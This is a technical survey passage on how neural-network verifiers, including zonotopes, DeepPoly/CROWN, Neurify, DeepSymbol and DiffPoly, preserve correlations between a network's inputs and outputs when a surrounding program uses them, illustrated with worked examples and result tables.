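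Sharing noise symbols between input and output matters more than the shape of the set, as Goubault and Putot had already shown for ordinary function calls. In *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (2009), they analyse a program that draws x from [−1, 1] and returns f(x) − x, where f adds 1 to a non-negative input and subtracts 1 from a negative one. The true result is always 1 or −1. Their method represents the input as e1 and the output of f as e1 + n1, where n1 is a new symbol, so the difference is n1, which lies in [−1, 1].

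They compare this with a zonotope of half the area around the same pairs of input and output. The smaller zonotope uses two new symbols, neither of them e1, to describe the function's copy of the input and the function's output. When the main program subtracts its own x, which is still e1, nothing cancels and the range is [−3, 3]. The tighter set gives a result three times as wide because it shares no symbol with the original input.

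This rules out some designs that look relational. Trapiello and colleagues describe an earlier tool that passed zonotopes instead of boxes between a network verifier and a verifier for the physical system. It kept the dependencies among the network's inputs and among its outputs, but lost those between inputs and outputs.

When the names are preserved, the link extends to variables the network never reads. If the program also has a variable w = 2x, then w has the form 2·e1, and y − w/2 gets the same range as d. Christakis and colleagues' exchange needs a final intersection to recover such a link, but here ordinary subtraction recovers it.

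Using one noise symbol for two different sources of uncertainty is a worse mistake than using two symbols for one source, because it makes the bounds unsound. A second random draw in the program therefore needs its own symbol, even if it has the same distribution as the first. Goubault and Putot follow this rule in *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008), where they model a filter that receives a new input between 0 and 1 at each step and give every input its own symbol.

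Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, face a case between these two. They run one network on two inputs, both between 0 and 1, that differ by at most 0.1. Giving both inputs the form 0.5 + 0.5·e1 would imply that they are always equal, which is unsound. Giving them unrelated symbols would allow them to differ by as much as 1. Their solution is to share most of the uncertainty and separate the rest:

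- first input: 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e2
- second input: 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e3

The difference is 0.05·e2 − 0.05·e3, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Athavale and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that this encoding covers exactly the allowed pairs of inputs. Their tool handled networks with a layer of 500 ReLUs, networks with six layers of 50, and inputs with up to 561 numbers. The previous method for this kind of property had reached 15 ReLUs.

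### Two outputs that share an error

The symbol e2 in the example stands for the error of the ReLU approximation. Keeping it is useful when a network has several outputs. Suppose the network has a second output that is always 0.1 higher than the first, so y1 = y and y2 = y + 0.1. Both depend on the same hidden unit:

- y1 = 0.0625 + 0.75·e1 + 0.1875·e2
- y2 = 0.1625 + 0.75·e1 + 0.1875·e2

Their difference is exactly 0.1, even though each form is only approximate, because the ReLU rule introduces the same error into both outputs. Plain intervals would give [−1.4, 1.6] for the difference. If the verifier kept e1 but gave each output its own error symbol, the range would be [−0.275, 0.475], and the verifier could not prove that y2 is larger. A program that picks the action with the highest score depends on this kind of comparison.

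The cancellation works only within one analysis of the network. If the program calls f twice on the same x and the verifier analyses each call separately, the second call introduces a new symbol e3 for the same error. The difference between the two results should be 0, but the verifier computes a range of [−0.375, 0.375].

Athavale and colleagues show this effect with two copies of a small network that receive the same inputs. Each copy has one unstable unit and adds its own error symbol, so subtracting the outputs gives [−1, 1]. A method from *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) avoids this by also passing through the layers a third zonotope that directly describes the difference between the two networks. It labels each symbol by whether it comes from the input or from a ReLU approximation, and in which network. For the two identical copies, the difference is 0 at the start and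 after every layer.

Debbas and colleagues found that sharing only the input symbols between two networks can help very little. They bound the error caused by quantisation, which means storing a network's numbers with fewer bits to reduce the resources needed to run it. Their method analyses the original and quantised networks separately and subtracts the resulting zonotopes. They tested it on ten networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with six hidden layers of 50 units, at three levels of precision and five input radii. A radius of 3 means that each input can vary by 3/256 in either direction. The table gives the average width of the computed error range, and its last column gives the results of an existing method that uses symbolic linear bounds.

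| Input radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | Symbolic linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes took 0.002 seconds on average, constrained zonotopes 0.382 and the symbolic bounds 0.564. Both kinds of zonotope gave tighter ranges than the symbolic bounds for narrow inputs and looser ones for wide inputs.

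The zonotope results in the table don't use symbols shared between the two networks. Debbas and colleagues also tried a version of the plain method in which both networks used the same input symbols. Its average width was 361.18, compared with 361.11 without sharing. The widest inputs dominate these averages. Sharing was slightly better for wide inputs and worse for narrow ones.

A likely reason is that the two networks still had separate symbols for the errors in their hidden layers. When input ranges are wide, many units are unstable, and their errors can far outweigh the part of the output that still depends linearly on the input. The same can happen when a program calls a single deep network. Even if the verifier preserves the symbol e1, little cancels when the program subtracts x if e1 has a small coefficient in the output.

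## DeepPoly-style bounds: linear limits traced back to the input

A zonotope encloses the graph of an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. DeepPoly also uses two lines but lets their slopes differ. In the example, this makes the range of d exact, provided the verifier subtracts x before it turns y into an interval.

### Two lines and an interval for each unit

DeepPoly comes from the group behind DeepZ. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, define it on a network written as a list of assignments, with a separate variable for every affine step and every ReLU. The variables carry numbers in the order in which the network computes them. For each variable the verifier stores:

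- one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, which may contain only variables with smaller numbers;
- an interval, which must contain every value that the linear bounds allow.

For an affine step or a stable ReLU, the unit's own formula serves as both linear bounds. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the upper bound is the line that joins the two ends of the graph:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

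The graph has two natural lower bounds, the lines 0 and z. Keeping both would give the smallest convex region around the graph, a triangle. DeepPoly keeps only one, because with both, substitution would produce 2^p lower bounds for an expression containing p units with positive weights, which is far too many in a large network. It chooses the line that leaves the smaller area between itself and the upper line. The area is u(u − l)/2 for the line 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for the line z, so DeepPoly uses slope 0 if u ≤ −l and slope 1 otherwise.

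In the example, z = x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The areas are 1.5 for slope 0 and 0.5 for slope 1, so DeepPoly chooses slope 1. Writing h for the hidden unit's output max(0, z), the bounds are z ≤ h ≤ 0.75z + 0.375. Since y = h − 0.5, this gives

x ≤ y ≤ 0.75x + 0.25

On the graph of y against x, these bounds enclose a triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (−1, −0.5) and (1, 1). Its area is 0.5, compared with 0.75 for DeepZ's parallelogram and 3 for the box. No zonotope has this shape, because zonotopes are symmetric about a centre and triangles are not. Neither the triangle nor the parallelogram contains the other. At x = 1, DeepPoly allows only the correct value, y = 1, while DeepZ allows anything from 0.625 to 1. At x = −1, DeepPoly's lower bound is −1, which is looser than DeepZ's −0.875.

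Slope 1 also widens the stored intervals. A ReLU never returns a negative number, but the line z falls to −0.5 at the left end, so DeepPoly must store [−0.5, 1.5] for h instead of [0, 1.5]. Singh and colleagues warn against storing 0 as the lower end because the interval would then exclude values that the linear bounds allow, and their other rules require it to include them all. The interval for y becomes [−1, 1], wider than the exact range that plain interval arithmetic finds.

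### Back-substitution

To bound an expression, DeepPoly replaces variables with their linear bounds, working backwards until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, the procedure is:

1. Write the expression as a constant plus a weighted sum of variables.
2. Replace the latest variables with their upper linear bounds where the weight is positive, and with their lower linear bounds where it is negative.
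3. Add up the weights of each variable that remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only inputs are left.
5. Replace each input with whichever end of its interval makes the result larger.

To find a lower bound, the verifier swaps upper and lower bounds throughout. Correlated quantities cancel in the third step, where the verifier combines the weights of a variable that appears more than once in the expression into one.

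The program's line d := y − x becomes d = h − 0.5 − x, and substitution gives:

- upper bound: 0.75(x + 0.5) + 0.375 − 0.5 − x = 0.25 − 0.25x, which is at most 0.5;
- lower bound: (x + 0.5) − 0.5 − x = 0.

So d lies in [0, 0.5], its true range, and the alarm cannot go off. The linear bound behind this range is still approximate. At x = −0.5, it allows d to be as high as 0.375, while the true value is 0.

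If the verifier first turns y into the interval [−1, 1] and then subtracts, the interval rule gives d in [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] = [−2, 2]. That is eight times as wide as the true range and wider than the box's [−1.5, 2]. Both calculations start from the same two lines for y and differ only in whether the verifier subtracts before or after converting to intervals. DeepPoly lets users save time by stopping back-substitution at any layer and using the intervals stored there. For d, stopping anywhere before x gives [−2, 2].

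The DeepPoly paper shows the same effect on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden layers of two units each, and two outputs. The task is to prove that the first output is always larger than the second. The intervals for the outputs are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], so they only bound the difference to [−1, 5.5], which includes negative values. Back-substitution on the difference gives [1, 4], which completes the proof, although the true range is [1, 3]. One hidden unit enters both outputs with weight 1, so it cancels in the difference before the verifier has to approximate it.

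Back-substitution takes more computation than pushing intervals forwards. For a network with L layers of at most n units, bounding one quantity takes time proportional to n²·L, because the verifier multiplies a row of weights by a matrix at each layer. It must also compute an interval for each ReLU's input before choosing that unit's lines, so it repeats the procedure for all n·L units. The total time is proportional to n³·L². After that, bounding another expression from the program adds only time proportional to n²·L.

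A linear programming solver, which finds the largest or smallest value of an expression under linear constraints, can find the tightest range that the stored bounds imply. The 2025 monograph by Singh and colleagues reports that back-substitution gives ranges of similar quality in less time. The monograph also compares domains on a small network where the first output must exceed the second. Subtracting the output intervals gives a lower bound of −1 on the difference, while a zonotope gives 0.11 and DeepPoly gives 0.2, so both relational methods prove the property. Neither is always tighter than the other, but DeepPoly is often more precise in practice, according to the monograph.

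### Running back-substitution through the program

DeepPoly's rules apply to any suitable assignment, whether in the network or in the surrounding program. The line d := y − x is an affine step like those inside the network. It is unusual only in that it uses the network's input x as well as its output y, and residual networks have similar connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A verifier can therefore treat the program's later statements as further layers and back-substitute through the program and network together.

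Current tools already support the necessary structure. According to the monograph, a verifier with a rule for each operation can handle any network architecture by following its computation graph, a diagram of which results feed into which operations. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) restates DeepPoly for arbitrary graphs without cycles. The allowed operations include adding and multiplying two units, and a unit's linear bounds may refer to units anywhere in the graph. Users can set where back-substitution stops and the order in which it replaces units.

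If a hidden unit contributes to an expression by two routes, the verifier should combine both contributions before it replaces the unit with a linear bound. Otherwise it may use the upper bound for one contribution and the lower bound for the other, and the two no longer cancel.

The same paper presents ProveSound, a tool that automatically checks whether a verifier's rules are sound for every network, which researchers used to do by hand. This is useful for programs, which may need rules that no network verifier has yet. The version of DeepPoly that the paper uses as its running example gives every unstable ReLU a lower slope of 0. In the example program, that version bounds d by [−1.5, 0.5], which is correct but much looser at the lower end than [0, 0.5].

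Programs fit this scheme only in part. DeepPoly requires the code to assign each variable once, so a statement such as x := x + y must store its result under a new name. Loops and branches do not fit into a graph without cycles unless the verifier unrolls or separates them first. The verifier must keep the bounds of all hidden units for as long as the program uses y, and make another pass through the network for every new expression.

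### Replacing the network with a summary

An input-output summary avoids these passes by keeping only one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound on each output, in terms of the network's inputs. In the example, the summary is x ≤ y ≤ 0.75x + 0.25, which no longer includes the hidden unit.

Many verifiers compute such a summary anyway. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presented CROWN at about the same time as DeepPoly. CROWN uses essentially the same linear bounds and back-substitution, and the monograph treats the two as one domain. CROWN's central theorem bounds each output f_j(x) between two explicit linear functions of x, for every input x in the analysed region. CROWN then takes the minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper one over the region, and reports those two numbers.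 A tool that passes only these numbers to a program verifier discards the link between input and output that it has already computed.

A summary is small, however many hidden units the network has. The Racetrack network of Christakis and colleagues has 14 inputs and 9 outputs, so its summary would consist of 18 linear functions with 15 numbers each, or 270 numbers. The summary could also be passed between the separate tools they use, as long as the program's domain can store linear inequalities.

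If the program combines a single output with the network's inputs, as in d := y − x, the summary is as precise as full back-substitution with the same lines. Multiplying y by a positive number does not change which lines the verifier uses inside the network, and multiplying it by a negative number only swaps the upper and lower bounds, both of which the summary contains.

Expressions with two outputs are different. Take the network from the zonotope section with outputs y1 = y and y2 = y + 0.1. Its summary is:

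- x ≤ y1 ≤ 0.75x + 0.25
- x + 0.1 ≤ y2 ≤ 0.75x + 0.35

The largest difference y2 − y1 that these bounds allow is (0.75x + 0.35) − x = 0.35 − 0.25x, which reaches 0.6 at x = −1. The smallest is (x + 0.1) − (0.75x + 0.25) = 0.25x − 0.15, which reaches −0.4 at x = −1. The verifier therefore gets [−0.4, 0.6] and cannot prove that y2 is larger than y1. Full back-substitution writes the difference as (h − 0.4) − (h − 0.5), so the hidden unit h cancels and the result is exactly 0.1, the same as with a zonotope that keeps the shared error symbol.

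The summary allows y2 to lie on its upper line while y1 lies on its lower line, although one hidden unit determines both. This can cancel the whole benefit of a relational description. For the DeepPoly paper's network with two outputs, the summary is

- first output: at least 1 and at most x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4
- second output: at least 0 and at most 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 1.5

where x1 and x2 are the inputs. The difference then lies in [−1, 5.5], exactly the range that the plain intervals gave, while full back-substitution gave [1, 4].

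The remedy is simple if the program's comparison is known in advance. Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote that their bounds improve if CROWN bounds the difference of two outputs directly, by subtracting one row of the last layer's weights from the other. A network verifier could return such bounds for every pair of outputs that the program later compares. With 9 outputs there are 36 pairs, which is manageable. A program that first multiplies the outputs by values unknown at the time of the call would need something more flexible.

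A summary also holds only for the inputs the verifier analysed, which in this example are those in [−1, 1]. At x = 2 the network returns 2, but the upper line gives 1.75. Reusing the summary there would be unsound, so the verifier has to check the range of x at each call. This check matters especially in feedback loops, where many tools use linear network bounds of this kind.

### Choosing slopes for the expression that follows

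The lower line for an unstable ReLU is sound for any slope λ between 0 and 1. In the example, the lower bound on y is then λ(x + 0.5) − 0.5, while the upper bound stays at 0.75x + 0.25. The table shows the resulting ranges for y and for two expressions that a program might compute from it.

| Lower slope λ | Range of y | Range of y − x | Range of y + x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.5, 1] | [−1.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 2] |
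| 0.75 | [−0.875, 1] | [−0.375, 0.5] | [−1.875, 2] |
| 1 | [−1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−2, 2] |
| True range | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−1.5, 2] |

As with zonotopes, the best slope depends on the code after the call. Here, though, the slope changes only the lower ends, because the upper line is separate. The verifier can therefore prove d ≤ 0.5 and rule out the alarm with any λ. If the program instead raised an alarm for x − y > 0.6, the verifier would need the lower end of y − x. With slope 0 it could prove only x − y ≤ 1.5, so it would fail to rule out an alarm that can never occur.

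The minimum-area rule does not guarantee the tightest bounds, even inside a network. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) notes that every lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 counts as tightest for an unstable ReLU, because raising the line on one side of the origin lowers it on the other. It also reports that tighter lines for individual units can produce looser bounds on the output.

Still, the rule does well on average. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the upper and lower lines the same slope, u/(u − l), and so encloses each ReLU in the same strip as DeepZ. They measured the largest image change each method could prove harmless. With lower slopes of 0 or 1 chosen by area, CROWN's limit was 19 to 21 percent larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and 26 percent larger on a seven-layer network for small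 colour photographs. Both networks had 1,024 units per layer, and CROWN took about twice as long.

A verifier can also adjust the slopes to suit the property being proved. α-CROWN, which the monograph describes as a prominent example, optimizes the lower slopes of all unstable units together by gradient descent. The running example has only one such slope, λ. The lower bound on y − x is 1.5(λ − 1), which rises with λ, so the search moves towards λ = 1. The lower bound on y is −0.5 − 0.5λ, which falls as λ grows, so a search for the tightest range of y moves towards λ = 0. Every slope along the way gives sound bounds, so the verifier can stop the search at any time.

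Tuning the network's bounds before passing them to the program can therefore weaken the link between x and y. The best lower bound on y alone is y ≥ −0.5, which does not involve x. A verifier that optimises the output range and returns the resulting bounds has removed half of the link that the program needs. To prove a lower bound on y − x, the verifier should tune the slopes for y − x, which it can do by adding the program's subtraction to the network as a last layer.

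When the later code is unknown, the verifier can keep both lower lines, y ≥ −0.5 and y ≥ x, in the summary. As with a constrained zonotope, a linear programming solver then finds the exact range of all three expressions in the table. Extra lines would multiply from layer to layer during back-substitution, but a few kept in the summary do not.

### Tracking the difference between two runs

Some programs call the same network twice on related inputs, for instance on two successive sensor readings. Suppose the example program computes f(x) and f(x + 0.1). The network never decreases and never rises faster than its input, so the difference f(x + 0.1) − f(x) always lies in [0, 0.1]. DeepPoly gives the hidden unit separate lines for each call:

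- x ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.75x + 0.25
- x + 0.1 ≤ f(x + 0.1) ≤ 0.8x + 0.3

These bounds put the difference in [−0.4, 0.5]. Full back-substitution gives no tighter interval, because the hidden unit has a different value in each call and nothing cancels until the verifier has replaced both values with their linear bounds.

DiffPoly, described in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024), addresses this case by storing linear bounds and intervals for each unit's value in the first run, its value in the second run, and the difference between the two. At an affine step, the constants cancel and the new difference is the weighted sum of the old ones. At a ReLU, DiffPoly uses the fact that the function never decreases and never rises faster than its input. If the two inputs differ by δ and δ is never negative, the outputs differ by at least 0 and at most δ. If δ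 is never positive, the outputs differ by at least δ and at most 0. If δ can have either sign, DiffPoly bounds the output difference above and below with sloping lines that cover both cases. In the example δ is 0.1, so DiffPoly returns [0, 0.1], which is exact.

The idea resembles the third zonotope that *Revisiting Differential Verification* passes through two networks, but here the difference has its own linear bounds and takes part in back-substitution. DiffPoly can also bound a difference by subtracting the separate bounds of the two runs, and it keeps whichever interval is tighter. In one small network, the separate bounds allow a hidden unit to differ by as much as 20.625 between runs, while the difference rule reduces this limit to 6.

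Banerjee and colleagues built a verifier called RaVeN around this domain. Its main task is to prove that no single small change, applied to several images at once, makes a network misclassify all of them. RaVeN passes its linear constraints to an optimisation solver, which proves the property if the smallest possible value of a certain quantity is not negative. For a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two runs, they report how this value depends on what the verifier keeps:

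| Constraints given to the solver | Smallest value |
|---|---|
| An input-output summary for each run | −5.306 |
| Constraints at every layer, with no differences between runs | −1.564 |
| Constraints at every layer, with DiffPoly's differences | 0 |

Only the analysis in the last row proves the property. The analyses in the first two rows use the same relation between the inputs of the two runs, so the improvement from −5.306 to −1.564 comes from keeping the hidden layers instead of a summary.

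The experiments on image classifiers show the same ordering. Banerjee and colleagues took random batches of five images and computed a guaranteed lower bound on the share that the network still classifies correctly under the worst shared change. On a small convolutional network for colour photographs, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, constraints at every layer guaranteed 15 percent on average. Adding the differences raised this to 37 percent. α,β-CROWN guaranteed 16 percent, and another verifier, MNBaB, guaranteed 25 percent. Both can split a problem into many cases to tighten their bounds, but they analysed each image separately. Input-output summaries were hardly better than analysing the images separately.

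RaVeN took 8.4 seconds on average for this network, compared with 0.5 seconds for the summaries and 23 to 40 seconds for the two verifiers that split cases. On the largest network for colour photographs, RaVeN took 185 seconds, most of it in the solver, and the summaries took 16. These tests compare runs of a classifier with no surrounding program, so they measure the value of relations between calls more directly than the value of a relation between y and x.

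DiffPoly can also work without the solver, which makes it fast enough to use inside a larger analysis. Banerjee and colleagues used it to check whether a network's predicted house price always moves in one direction as a certain feature increases. With the input range split into ten parts, DiffPoly proved this for 95 or 96 of 98 test cases, depending on the size of the range. A specialised earlier method proved all 98 but took 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.02 for DiffPoly.

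RaVeN adds constraints for every pair of runs, so 5 runs need constraints for 10 pairs, and 20 runs need them for 190. The monograph describes two successors that address RaVeN's limits. RACoon replaces the fixed bounds with adjustable ones and uses gradient descent to tune them jointly across all the runs for the particular relation being proved. This makes it scale better, but it can't prove more than RaVeN's constraints allow. RABBit gains precision by splitting individual ReLUs into cases, so that each of those units is linear within a case.

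## Symbolic linear expressions and what they drop at a ReLU

DeepPoly stores bounds in terms of earlier units and substitutes only when it has an expression to bound. Most symbolic domains substitute sooner. They keep an interval for each variable, as a box does, plus one or two linear expressions over earlier variables. If y has the expression x + 1, the verifier can compute that y − x is 1 whatever the intervals are. These expressions represent affine steps exactly, so the methods in this family differ mainly in how they treat an unstable ReLU. In the example program, two of the three best-known treatments lose the relation between x and y entirely.

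### Expressions next to intervals in ordinary programs

Program analysts used symbolic linear expressions before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* (Miné, 2006) presents two ways to simplify an expression before an analyser applies its interval rules.

The first, linearisation, rewrites an expression as a constant plus a weighted sum of program variables, where the constant and the weights may be intervals. It turns 3X − X into 2X, so for X in [0, 1] the range is [0, 2] instead of [−1, 3]. In a product of two variables, the analyser has to replace one factor with its interval, and the choice of factor affects the computed range. Miné's example is T := X·Y − X·Z + Z, with X in [0, 1], Y in [0, 0.1] and Z in [0, 0.2]. The true range of T is [0, 0.2]. Replacing X in both products gives [0, 0.3], while replacing Y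 and Z gives [−0.2, 0.3], the same range as plain interval arithmetic.

Linearisation only helps within one line of code, but the second method, symbolic constant propagation, works across lines. The analyser records the expression last assigned to each variable and can substitute it when the variable appears in a later assignment or test. Suppose X lies in [0, 1] and the program runs Y := X and then Z := X − 0.5·Y. Substituting X for Y and simplifying gives 0.5·X, whose range is [0, 0.5]. If the analyser also replaces each X with [0, 1] before simplifying, it gets [−0.5, 1] because of the dependency problem. Miné therefore advises against substituting expressions that contain no variables.

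Both methods fit easily into an existing analyser because they change only the expressions it evaluates and keep the same interval rules. A rewrite is sound if the new expression allows every value that the old one could take in the states under analysis.

Miné added the methods to Astrée, an analyser that checks aircraft control software for run-time errors. On a 400,000-line program, alarms (possible errors that Astrée could not rule out) fell from 282 to 0, and the running time fell from 22 hours to 14. Each pass took up to 25 percent longer, but the tighter ranges settled after fewer passes. Memory use hardly changed.

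But these methods do not improve the result for the example program. Written as ordinary code, its ReLU is h := z, followed by a branch that sets h to 0 if h is negative. On one path h has the expression z, and on the other it is 0. Where the paths meet, Miné's join keeps an expression only if it is identical on both, so h is left with just its interval, [0, 1.5]. The analyser then computes d as h − 0.5 − x and gets [−1.5, 2], the same range as the box.

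### Three treatments of an unstable unit

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which stores a lower and an upper linear expression for each unit. ReluVal substitutes at every layer, so both expressions contain only the network's inputs. The paper illustrates this with a small network that steers an aircraft. Its inputs are the distance a to another aircraft, between 4 and 6, and the other aircraft's angle of approach b, between 1 and 5. Two hidden units compute 2a + 3b and a + b, and the output is their difference. Plain intervals give [0, 22] for the output, which is too wide to prove that the steering angle stays below 20. The symbolic expressions simplify to a + 2b, which lies in [6, 16].

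Both of those units are stable. At an unstable unit, ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0. It keeps the upper expression if its minimum is positive, which can happen in deeper layers where the two expressions differ. Otherwise it replaces the upper expression with its maximum. In the example, both expressions are x + 0.5, with a minimum of −0.5 and a maximum of 1.5, so ReluVal reduces the hidden unit to [0, 1.5], and d returns to [−1.5, 2].

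DeepSymbol, one of the two network analysers in the Racetrack experiments, uses the method Yang, Liu and colleagues developed in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019). It stores one expression per unit, over the inputs and some extra symbols, and like ReluVal it substitutes at each assignment. An unstable unit gets a new symbol s, which can take any value from 0 to the unit's upper bound. In the example, s lies in [0, 1.5] and y is s − 0.5. The difference d is s − 0.5 − x, and since nothing relates s to x, the range of d is again [−1.5, 2].

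The new symbol is still useful if the network has a second output. With y1 = y and y2 = y + 0.1, as in the earlier sections, DeepSymbol computes y2 − y1 as (s − 0.4) − (s − 0.5) = 0.1, which is exact. ReluVal has only constants left, so it gets [−1.4, 1.6].

Neurify, ReluVal's successor, keeps part of the link to the input. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, replace the two constants with two sloping lines. If an expression E ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the rule is

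lower bound: u/(u − l) · E

upper bound: u/(u − l) · (E − l)

Neurify applies the first line to the lower expression and the second to the upper one, each with its own l and u. In the example both expressions are x + 0.5, so the two lines are parallel:

- the hidden unit lies between 0.75x + 0.375 and 0.75x + 0.75;
- y lies between 0.75x − 0.125 and 0.75x + 0.25;
- d lies between −0.25x − 0.125 and −0.25x + 0.25, and so in [−0.375, 0.5].

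This rules out the alarm. The range equals DeepZ's because both methods enclose the ReLU in the same strip. The largest error at the unit is 0.375, compared with 1.5 for ReluVal's constants.

Neurify has no symbol for the error that both outputs share, so it loses the exact link between them and bounds y2 − y1 by [−0.275, 0.475]. It does keep some of the link between input and output, which DeepSymbol loses while keeping the exact link between outputs. Any link that a verifier drops at the unstable unit is missing from every later expression it builds.

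All three methods gave much tighter bounds inside networks when measured. ReluVal's expressions removed 85.67 percent of the error in the output bounds from plain intervals, and Neurify's lines cut on average 59.64 percent more overestimation than ReluVal's. Yang and colleagues bounded one output of a digit classifier with 300 hidden units over a range of altered images. The bounds were 93.6 apart with intervals, 52.1 with zonotopes and 12.4 with intervals plus their symbolic method.

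They also prove that their method is more precise than zonotopes on fully connected networks. The proof concerns zonotopes that analyse the two cases of an unstable ReLU separately and then join the results, which destroys the relations among unstable units. It does not apply to DeepZ, whose range for d is much narrower than DeepSymbol's.

### New variables that keep their bounds

*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) presents DPNeurifyFV, a tool that combines DeepSymbol's new symbol with sloping linear bounds. For selected unstable units, the tool stores the unit's two bounds and treats the unit as a fresh variable in later layers. It substitutes the stored bounds only when it needs a range. The bounds come from DeepPoly, so their slopes can differ.

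Giving the hidden unit a fresh variable h preserves both links in the example. The two outputs are h − 0.5 and h − 0.4, so their difference is exactly 0.1. The program's subtraction computes d = h − 0.5 − x, and substituting the bounds x + 0.5 and 0.75x + 0.75 for h gives the exact range of d, [0, 0.5].

DPNeurifyFV would not introduce this variable, since the example has only one hidden layer and DPNeurifyFV allows no such variables in the last hidden layer. It excludes them because they could not cancel before the output. That reasoning holds if the analysis ends at the network's output, but if a program then combines the outputs, the variables can still cancel. A verifier for network calls should therefore lift the restriction.

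However, each fresh variable replaces its unit's whole expression, so the earlier variables in that expression can no longer cancel until the tool substitutes the bounds back. In one test, an older rule that introduced fresh variables as early as possible tightened the output bound at first, then made it much looser as their number grew. Kern and colleagues therefore allow at most 20 fresh variables in total, and in each layer they introduce them for at most half of the units that are not always 0. They choose the unstable units with the widest ranges to receive them.

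The tests covered 180 tasks about networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with a limit of 60 seconds per task. The tool solved 178 of them in a total of 53 seconds. Without fresh variables, it solved 169 and took 1,391 seconds. The tool splits the input range whenever its bounds are too loose, so tighter bounds leave fewer pieces to check and save time.

Szász and Bánhelyi found a similar gap without any splitting. On their six networks, with input intervals 0.1 wide, a symbolic method that adds a new variable for each unstable unit gave output ranges 1.7 wide on average. The average width was 420 with separate lower and upper expressions and no new variables, and 1,066 with plain intervals. The new variables account for only part of the gap between 1.7 and 420, because the method with separate expressions also replaced the lower expression with 0 at every unstable unit.

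Fresh variables still lose some correlations. If two hidden units always have the same value, each gets its own variable, and the bounds on those variables allow the values to differ. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the triangle around an unstable ReLU has the same weakness when a verifier applies it to one unit at a time. Some methods avoid this by bounding several units together.

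### Returning an expression to the program

Neurify's result for the example fits directly into Miné's domain, because his expressions may contain intervals. The network verifier can return

y = 0.75x + [−0.125, 0.25]

and the program analyser stores this next to the interval for y. At the line d := y − x, it substitutes and simplifies to −0.25x + [−0.125, 0.25], which gives [−0.375, 0.5]. The analyser needs no zonotopes or systems of inequalities for this.

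This depends on the substitution policy. Miné also describes a cautious policy that never substitutes an expression containing an interval of more than one value, because the analyser treats each occurrence of such an interval as a separate choice. Under that policy, the analyser would not use the returned expression and would compute d from the box. In deeper networks, the lower and upper lines usually have different slopes, so the analyser must store two expressions for y or widen them to a single strip.

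Overwriting a variable can also lose the correlation. Suppose the program draws x from [0, 1], where the unit is stable and the network returns y = x. The program then runs x := x + 1 and computes y − x, whose true value is −1. The stored expression for y is x, which is wrong once x changes. Miné's rule replaces x in every stored expression with the expression for its old value. A random draw has no such expression, so y loses its expression and keeps only the interval [0, 1]. The new x, in [1, 2], has no expression either, so the analysis computes the range of y − x as [−2, 0].

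A zonotope avoids this problem because the program cannot assign a new value to a noise symbol. The old x, which y holds, is 0.5 + 0.5·e1, the new x is 1.5 + 0.5·e1, and y − x is exactly −1. A symbolic analyser can do the same by storing the draw under a name that the program never assigns, such as x0, and then setting x := x0. After the update, x is x0 + 1 and y is x0, so y − x is again −1. Controllers need this precaution because they overwrite their state at every step.

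### Combining domains

In a reduced product, an analyser runs several domains side by side and uses each to tighten the others. Mazzucato and Urban (2021) measured the benefit in *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* using Libra, a tool that checks whether a network's decisions depend on a sensitive input such as gender. Libra reads the network as a Python program made of assignments and calls to a ReLU function. Its product combines DeepPoly, Neurify and a symbolic domain that treats unstable units as DeepSymbol does. The domains exchange the intervals they compute for each unit.

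Libra first divides the inputs into regions and analyses a region exactly only if few enough units are unstable there. Tighter intervals leave fewer units unstable, so Libra can analyse more of the input space. The table gives the percentage of the input space it could analyse for five networks that predict income, with a limit of five unstable units per region.

| ReLUs in the network | Boxes | Symbolic | DeepPoly | Neurify | Product |
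|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 99.4 |
| 12 | 69.1 | 76.7 | 66.4 | 64.6 | 77.3 |
| 20 | 41.0 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 68.2 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 34.7 | 38.7 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| 45 | 1.7 | 43.8 | 51.2 | 50.6 | 55.5 |

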